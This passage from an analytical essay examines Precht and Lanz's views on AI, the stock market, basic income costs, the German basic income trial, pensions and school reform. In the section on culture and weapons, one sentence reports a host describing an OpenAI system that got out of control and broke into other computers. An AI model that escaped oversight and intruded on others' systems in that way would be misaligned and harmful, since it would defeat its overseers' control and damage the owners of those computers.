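Share prices took longer to turn than his remark might suggest. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, set another record in October, three months after the episode. On 5 November it fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below that record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). A further drop on 4 December left it slightly lower. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), pointed to investors' worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. That fear supports Lanz, because it connects the political backlash with the market, but a fall of about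 12 percent from the peak does not mean that the boom is "completely over".

On the technology, Precht's caution was justified, because the models were still improving quickly in December, whatever had cooled in America by July. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google had released four models in seven weeks. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, until then a major open problem in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) describes.

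The prediction about the presidential election can't be tested until November 2028. The local votes make it more plausible than it was in July, but a presidential campaign covers many more subjects than a ballot measure on one building. Both candidates may also promise protection from AI, in which case the promise would not decide the race. Lanz was predicting what voters would reward and gave no sign that he wanted it. As recently as March, he had argued against Precht that bans were the wrong approach.

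### Culture, weapons and control

Two weeks after the July episode, Precht talked about AI on "Apokalypse & Filterkaffee". None of his remarks quoted in Express mention jobs. The host, Markus Feldenkirchen, began with an OpenAI system that had got out of control and broken into other computers like a street thug. Precht replied that he had no "Terminator fantasies". He worried most that people will be incredibly rich in information and other people's insights but will no longer connect any experience with them. He called the result "kulturelle Versteppung", a culture drying out into steppe.

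The argument assumes that people acquire culture by doing things themselves, and that they will stop doing them once a machine supplies the result. The first assumption is plausible, because someone who has struggled to write a poem reads other poems differently. The second is much less certain. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people seem wise without having learned anything, but readers continued to think for themselves. A defender of Precht could answer that people still have to read a book, whereas a chatbot will read it for them and write the essay too. Even so, people may go on writing, drawing and making music for pleasure when they no longer need to, which is roughly what Precht hoped for in 2022.

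Precht was also horrified by the growing enthusiasm for AI weapons and said that the world should outlaw them as it had outlawed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The nuclear comparison is poor, because the states that have nuclear weapons never accepted a ban. Precht did not expect a ban on AI weapons until an accident had taught people how dangerous they were. He added that nobody knows exactly how AI learns, and that humans may at some point be unable to control it. This is compatible with his dismissal of the idea of an evil machine, since a system can do great damage without any intent to harm.

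On his television programme of 20 October, Lanz reacted to a far more drastic warning from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who had told the American broadcaster NBC that AI could trigger events in which up to a billion people die. Ewald reports that Lanz said his reflex was to be furious. But Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht* reports that he himself warned urgently of the consequences that same evening, after the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit had described how fast the technology was advancing. Lanz may have objected to the size of Gates's number, or to hearing it from a man who had made his fortune in software, as his one quoted sentence fits either reading.

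### What changed after ChatGPT

Precht's statements of 2022 and 2026 can be compared, but there is little evidence from the years between. He was still giving the talk named after his 2022 book when the organisers described a volume he published in 2023 as recent. The announcement's wording about the end of work may be the organisers' own, but Precht would hardly have kept using the title if he had given up the thesis. No dated remarks by either host from the podcast episodes of 2023 to 2025 fill this gap.

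In 2022 Precht wrote that the move to a society organised around meaning had long been under way. In the episode of 6 February 2026 he conceded that AI's promise of ever less work had not yet come true, but said Germans already had the mentality of people living in such a society. His "not yet" still allows for his forecast to come true. He had also warned in 2022 that people overestimate the short-term effects of technology, so a slow start does not contradict his theory, though it does weaken his case for urgency.

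Precht's emphasis has changed more than his views. In 2022 he wanted to show how much real progress the upheaval made possible, whereas in July 2026 he talked about cultural decline, weapons and loss of control. But he had already warned in his 2020 book, before ChatGPT, against mistaking technical optimisation for the purpose of human life, and his views on political backlash have hardly changed. Generative AI gave him more pressing examples and seems to have made him more pessimistic. However, a newspaper's choice of quotations may exaggerate his pessimism, and one interview is not enough to show that he now cares less about work.

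Lanz's views before and after generative AI can't be compared, because his documented views on AI companies and on voters' fear of AI all date from 2026. In July of that year he declared the AI boom over, in October he warned about rapid progress, and in December he found Musk's vision of humanoid robots wildly unsettling. He may not have changed his mind, since someone can consistently think that investors have promised too much and that the technology is dangerous. The settings also differed, as he was chatting with Precht in July and questioning a researcher in October.

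## Basic income and schooling as remedies

Precht's remedies follow from his idea of what work is for. Episode 34 of the podcast, from late April 2022, dealt with the Christian and industrial roots of the work ethic. Precht gives a similar history in *Freiheit für alle*, where he writes that work is a Christian inheritance of almost two thousand years and that the first industrial revolution then produced a society built on achievement and wages. If people acquired this attitude, they can also outgrow it, but the history doesn't show whether they are doing so now.

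### Toil, pride and the meaning society

Lanz devoted his television programme of 14 April 2022 to the future of work and insisted that his guests first settle what work currently is. The best account of the discussion is *Die „Zukunft der Arbeit“* by Leon Hartmann (2022), who was a doctoral student of philosophy and coordinated a team at FRIBIS, a basic income research institute in Freiburg.

Precht argued on the programme that wage labour wrongly combines toil (*laborare*), which is painful and fit for slaves, with making something "worauf man stolz ist" ("that one is proud of"), which he derived from *facere*. Hartmann calls this derivation rather free. The distinction is useful even though word origins can't show how people feel about their jobs today. A joiner may be proud of a table but hate writing the invoice for it, a task Precht would gladly leave to a machine.

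Precht expects a "meaning society" once people judge their jobs by whether the work is worth doing. In rich countries, he writes, people have for some time worked less to survive than to belong, and they now increasingly ask whether their work is worthwhile. The freedom to decide how to spend one's time then replaces work as the most important good. He points out that even Germans with jobs spend only a tenth of their lives at work, or a seventh of their waking hours. The figure is about right, since forty years at 1,600 hours a year come to 9 percent of an eighty-year life, but it includes childhood and retirement. During those forty working years, a job takes up more than a quarter of a person's waking time.

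Precht also cites the millions of Americans who did not return to their old jobs after the pandemic, and the lorry drivers and waiters in western Europe who looked for something else. Many of them may just have found better-paid jobs, which would still be wage labour.

Monika Schnitzer, an economics professor and another of Lanz's guests, disagreed with Precht about the history of work and its role today. She said that people have always worked to provide for themselves, and that they benefited when the division of labour and money led to wage labour. In her view, work gives most people's lives meaning because it provides friends and a daily structure as well as an income. Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini, an engineer and automation expert, was closer to Precht. She objected that society does not properly recognise care work because it is unpaid.

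Oddly, Schnitzer's view of people fits Precht's policy better than her own. If most people enjoy going to work for reasons besides money, they will keep working when they receive a basic income. More of them will quit if, as Precht says, people are becoming less attached to work, and he can welcome that only if machines take over the work they leave undone.

### The dispute over idleness

Three weeks later, in episode 36 of the podcast on 6 May 2022, Lanz began by quoting the business journalist Rainer Hank, who had described a world with basic income as a dull land of plenty in which people do nothing meaningful, and called this the "misery of plenty". Lanz did not necessarily share this view.

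Precht replied that Hank had confused cause and effect, since automation would cause the unemployment and basic income would be the response to it. His argument depends on that unemployment arriving, and by 2026 it had not. Even if it does, basic income could make it worse. If machines displace two million people and a basic income persuades another million to stop working, Precht is right about the first group and Hank about the second.

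On the television programme, Schnitzer objected that people who receive an unconditional payment would get the message "Von euch erwarte ich eigentlich gar nichts" ("I don't really expect anything of you"). She said that Germany already had a kind of basic income in housing benefit and Hartz IV, the means-tested benefit of the time, but that this system also helped people to find work and demanded that they want it. Precht answered that basic income is an alternative to the compulsion to work, not to work itself.

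How much compulsion a basic income removes depends on the amount, because a payment that covers rent and food in a small eastern German town may not cover the rent in Munich. Precht also doesn't oppose all compulsion. In an interview with Furger (2019), *«Algebra braucht kaum jemand im Leben. Das ist verschwendete Zeit»*, he wanted everyone to do two compulsory years of social service, one after school and one after retirement. He evidently expects people to contribute something, but not necessarily by earning a wage.

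Precht has since come closer to Schnitzer on the effects of welfare. Express' *„Alles soll der Staat regeln“* reports that in July 2026 both hosts complained that a sense of responsibility is dying out in Germany, and blamed the welfare state among other things. Precht could reply that he objects to a welfare state that takes decisions away from people, whereas a basic income leaves the decisions to them. But he would still have to explain why, if state support weakens responsibility, a much larger payment without conditions would not.

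Hartmann saw a different kind of contradiction, between two of Precht's claims about work. On television Precht said that people increasingly want self-determined work. On the podcast he said that basic income would make more part-time work possible, so that people would identify less with their jobs and find unpleasant ones attractive again. These claims could both be true, because a cleaner might work twenty hours a week for the money and seek self-determination in a choir or a workshop. The bigger problem is practical, because if all cleaners halve their hours, employers need twice as many of them when everybody can afford to refuse the job. Wages for cleaning would probably have to rise a lot. Precht might well approve, but hospitals and offices would then also bear part of the cost of basic income.

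### What it would cost

In *Jäger, Hirten, Kritiker* Precht proposed a basic income of €1,500 a month, funded by a tax on financial transactions. He told Furger that the basic income would be tax-free and that people would pay tax on additional earnings only above a certain sum. Recipients of Hartz IV had to give up almost everything they earned, so taking a job hardly paid. Precht said his model would dramatically increase the incentive to work. He expected a few lazy people to stay lazy, but no one else to become so.

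A basic income of €1,500 a month for each of Germany's roughly 70 million adults would cost €1.26 trillion a year gross, more than a quarter of the country's annual economic output. At €1,200 a month, it would still cost about €1 trillion a year.

The net burden is smaller than the gross cost, because most taxpayers would get back part or all of what they pay. Suppose a new flat tax on all other income covers the whole cost. If *b* is the yearly basic income, *t* the tax rate and *y* a person's other income, that person gains *b* − *t* × *y* and breaks even at *y* = *b* / *t*. To cover the cost, *t* must equal *b* divided by the average income, so the break-even point is always the average income, however high the payment is. If adults have an average taxable income of €40,000, a basic income of €18,000 a year requires a rate of 45 percent, on top of existing taxes.

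| Other income per year | New tax at 45% | Basic income | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | €18,000 | +€18,000 |
| €20,000 | €9,000 | €18,000 | +€9,000 |
| €40,000 | €18,000 | €18,000 | €0 |
| €60,000 | €27,000 | €18,000 | −€9,000 |
| €100,000 | €45,000 | €18,000 | −€27,000 |

A few very high incomes raise the average above what most people earn, so a majority would gain as long as everyone went on earning as before. The millionaire who receives the same sum as a cashier would pay far more than that sum in tax. The table also ignores the benefits that the state could abolish. If those savings and other taxes covered a third of the cost, the rate would fall to 30 percent and the break-even income would rise to €60,000. But the people who lose those benefits or pay the other taxes would bear that third of the cost.

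Precht's tax-free allowance pushes the tax rate up. If the first €10,000 of earnings is exempt, the state may have to tax everything above that at almost 60 percent. An unemployed person then has a strong reason to take a small job, as Precht says, but a nurse who already works full-time has little reason to do an extra shift. His promise about incentives is therefore convincing only for people who earn little or nothing.

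A transaction tax would avoid this and fit his theory better. In 2019 he expected that those still in work would be unable to support those who were not, and if wage labour shrinks, so does the revenue from taxing wages. But to raise €1.26 trillion at a rate of 0.1 percent, Germany would have to tax trades worth €1,260 trillion a year, about 280 times its economic output. Many of those trades earn the trader much less than 0.1 percent and would stop or move abroad. Sweden abolished such a tax in 1991, after much of the trading in its shares had moved to London. A transaction tax could raise some of the money, but most would have to come from taxes on incomes, profits, wealth or consumption.

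Precht has been more optimistic about public support for a basic income than about the present pension system. Three quarters of Swiss voters rejected a basic income in a 2016 referendum, but he told Furger he was astonished that so many had supported it. He would not have expected even 5 percent to do so in a country with so little need for it.

### What the German trial showed

*Freiheit für alle* has a chapter arguing that model trials of basic income are not much use. Hartmann similarly argues that Precht's belief that people will go on working can hardly be proved until a whole country has a basic income. A large German trial has since produced results more favourable to Precht than his scepticism about such trials would suggest.

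DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, ran the trial with Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that campaigns for basic income. More than two million people applied to take part, DW reports. The researchers chose almost 1,700 of them and picked 122 at random to receive €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024, while the rest served as a comparison group, according to the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. About 140,000 private donors funded the trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. Because the recipients were picked at random, any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the money.

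*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic income recipients neither withdrew from the labour market nor significantly reduced their working hours. Their mental health and life satisfaction improved, and they gave almost 8 percent of the money to charity or to family and friends. They also saved more and felt more in control of their lives, according to *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025).

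*Basic income and labor supply*, a more technical paper by Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), shows how uncertain the result is. Economic theory does not settle whether people with a basic income work more or less, because they can afford to refuse a bad job but can also hold out for one in which they will stay longer. In the trial, the researchers found no effect on whether people had a job, a small increase in education or training, and a small shift towards part-time work that they could not distinguish from chance. If that shift is real, the state loses revenue equal to about 7.5 percent of the payments. For a national scheme with the same monthly sum, that would add some €75 billion a year to the cost, though a projection from 122 people to 70 million is unreliable.

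The trial is good evidence against Hank's picture of general idleness. Schnitzer's worry about the message also looks weaker, since the recipients knew nobody expected anything of them and kept working. But they were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had middling incomes at the start, unlike the displaced clerks in their fifties whom Precht worries about. They also knew the money would end after three years, which gave them a good reason not to give up their careers.

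More importantly, the recipients did not have to pay the taxes that a national basic income requires. Donors gave them €1,200, and their wages were taxed as before. A national scheme would also tax every additional hour of work much more heavily. Employers might offer lower wages if everybody had a second income, or higher ones if nobody needed the job. Precht is right that a trial of this kind cannot settle such questions, but his opponents can say the same, and he has no other evidence that would settle them.

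### Pensions

In 2026 the hosts have argued more about pensions than about basic income. Under Germany's pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. A government commission proposed reforms in June, and Express' *Lanz und Precht geraten aneinander* reports that Precht found not a single spectacular structural proposal in them. He said that in ten to fifteen years two working people will have to support one pensioner, and that the system already needs more than €100 billion a year from the federal budget. Lanz objected strongly, saying this was too apocalyptic for him. He was encouraged by young politicians on his programme who no longer gloss over problems, but Precht thought they should be screaming, unless their parents had bought them a flat.

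Lanz's reply is about the mood rather than the numbers. Reinhold Thiede, an expert quoted by the Katholische Akademie in Bayern (2026), gave a better answer. He pointed out that people have predicted a demographic crisis for decades, yet workers now pay a smaller share of their wages into the pension system than in the 1980s, and pensions have risen in real terms.

A conversation in late August touched on AI, which the June dispute, as reported, had not. The government planned to abolish "retirement at 63", the popular name for the pension without deductions after 45 years of contributions. Thorsten Frei, who leads the Christian Democrats in parliament, ruled out a compromise, according to *Frei schließt Kompromiss bei Frührente aus* (2026). In Express' *„Milchmädchenrechnung“*, Precht calls the debate one of the most senseless in the country. He argues that technical progress reduces the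 amount of work, that AI strengthens this trend, and that everyone will have to work less in the medium term. He therefore considers it false logic to make people work longer because they live longer. He thinks politicians demand it only because they do not dare to reinvent the pension system.

If the average pension is half the average wage, each worker has to contribute about 17 percent of their wages when there are three workers per pensioner, and 25 percent when there are two. If AI then cuts the amount of paid work by a fifth and hourly wages stay the same, the rate rises from 25 to 31 percent. Less work makes the present pension system harder to pay for, so Precht's forecast supports finding a new source of money rather than early retirement.

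Higher productivity does not solve the problem by itself. German pensions rise roughly in line with wages, so if AI makes workers more productive and better paid, it also makes pensions more expensive. If the gains go to profits instead, contributions from wages do not rise. The state would then have to tax the profits, or pensioners would have to own part of the companies. The commission proposed a step toward the second option, a pension partly funded by investments. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Die Rentenreform unter der Lupe* (2026) discusses these plans and why much of the money might go into American shares. If AI enriches shareholders at the expense of workers, this reform is more relevant than Precht allowed.

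Precht's better argument in August does not depend on a forecast. He said that companies often do not want qualified people over 60 because they are expensive and unfamiliar with AI. If so, a higher retirement age will bring in more contributions but also leave more older people unemployed. Express reports only that Lanz asked a question during this part of the conversation, so his own view of retirement at 63 is unclear.

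### Schools for a society with less wage labour

Precht wants schools to change because he thinks they prepare children for jobs that machines will do. He told Furger in 2019 that the state once worked out how many teachers, lawyers, clerks and craftsmen it needed and built a school system to supply them. Pupils did as they were told in return for marks, and later, as workers, in return for wages. He saw the result when his bank changed its online system and its telephone staff could answer only questions that fitted their training. He said a machine can do that, but people will still need someone who cares about their problem and solves it.

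His last chapter in *Freiheit für alle* sets out twelve principles for the schools of the future, following one on how to preserve curiosity. The 2019 interview shows what he has in mind in practice:

- Schools would abolish marks and most separate subjects.
- After about the sixth year, pupils would leave their classes and join "learning houses", modelled on English colleges, where the same teachers look after them until they finish.
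- They would work at their own pace on longer projects that suit their interests, though some goals would remain compulsory for all.
- They would do less advanced mathematics, since chess and philosophy also teach logical thinking.
- Future teachers would give a trial lesson to a few hundred pupils, as in a casting show.

The school reform is closely connected with basic income. Precht admitted to Furger that some people would not know what to do with their free time and might become alcoholics. He argued that children who learn only for marks will probably become depressed when they later lose their job and the wage that rewards them, while those who have learned to work for their own sake will cope. The meaning society therefore depends on the school reform. Since schooling takes more than a decade, the reform would help today's pupils but not a bank clerk who loses a job in the next few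 years.

Research on motivation gives him some support. In 1999 the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments and found that people who expect a reward for an interesting task often lose interest in it. But the rewards were mostly money or prizes rather than school marks, and many school tasks are not interesting to begin with.

Precht's plan for self-directed projects has a more serious problem. The learning researchers Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued in 2006 that beginners learn less when teachers give them little guidance. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, and beginners who must find both the method and the answer soon exceed that limit. Experts do well with open problems because they already know a great deal. Precht's example of a pupil who learns to solve problems by writing a poem works better if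 the pupil has already read some poems.

Schools also cannot easily replace stored knowledge with understanding. In a 1988 experiment by Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie, weak readers who knew a lot about baseball understood a text about a baseball game better than good readers who knew little about it. Precht said that knowing the date of the battle of Issus is mere knowledge, while education means asking whether Alexander's great-power politics made sense. Even this example depends on stored knowledge, because a pupil who has never heard of Alexander cannot ask that question.

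Generative AI has made Precht more worried about what children no longer learn. In November 2026, shortly after publishing his book *Auserzählt?* ("All Told?"), on how AI abolishes culture, he warned in Passau that children who get an answer to every question will no longer develop real curiosity. News.at's *Philosoph Precht* (2026) quotes his complaint that they no longer see why they should learn anything. They need not read music to compose or learn to paint, so skills that people developed over thousands of years are reduced to pressing a button. In 2019, however, he had called advanced algebra a waste of time because hardly anyone needs it in life. By that standard, many children could do without musical notation too. He now seems to value some skills for how learning them shapes people, which is also the usual defence of algebra.

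In *Richard David Precht über KI*, an interview with Sichrovsky (2026), Precht called for the education ministers of the German-speaking countries to meet and reinvent schools. He said schools used to offer knowledge that children could not get at home, but should now teach understanding, curiosity and judgement. He called lessons in using AI illusory nonsense, because a teacher needs less than an hour to explain that pupils who depend on AI will stop thinking for themselves. This dismissal seems hasty. He also said that pupils let AI do their homework and hide phones in the toilets to consult it during exams. If so, an hour's warning will hardly stop them, and learning to find the mistake in a chatbot's answer would be good training in the judgement he wants schools to teach.

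In the same interview, Precht described instant answers as an intellectual land of plenty, where people eventually do nothing but gorge themselves and let themselves go. This is very close to Hank's picture of basic income in the 2022 podcast, which Precht had rejected. He can defend the difference by arguing that money leaves people free to write, build or look after others, whereas a chatbot does the writing for them. But he now assumes that people stop making an effort when nothing forces them to, while his case for basic income depends on most people continuing to make one.

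There is no record of Lanz proposing a comparable programme for schools. His closest remarks are about upbringing. Express reports that in the July 2026 conversation on responsibility, he and Precht also blamed "lawnmower parents", who clear every obstacle out of their children's way.
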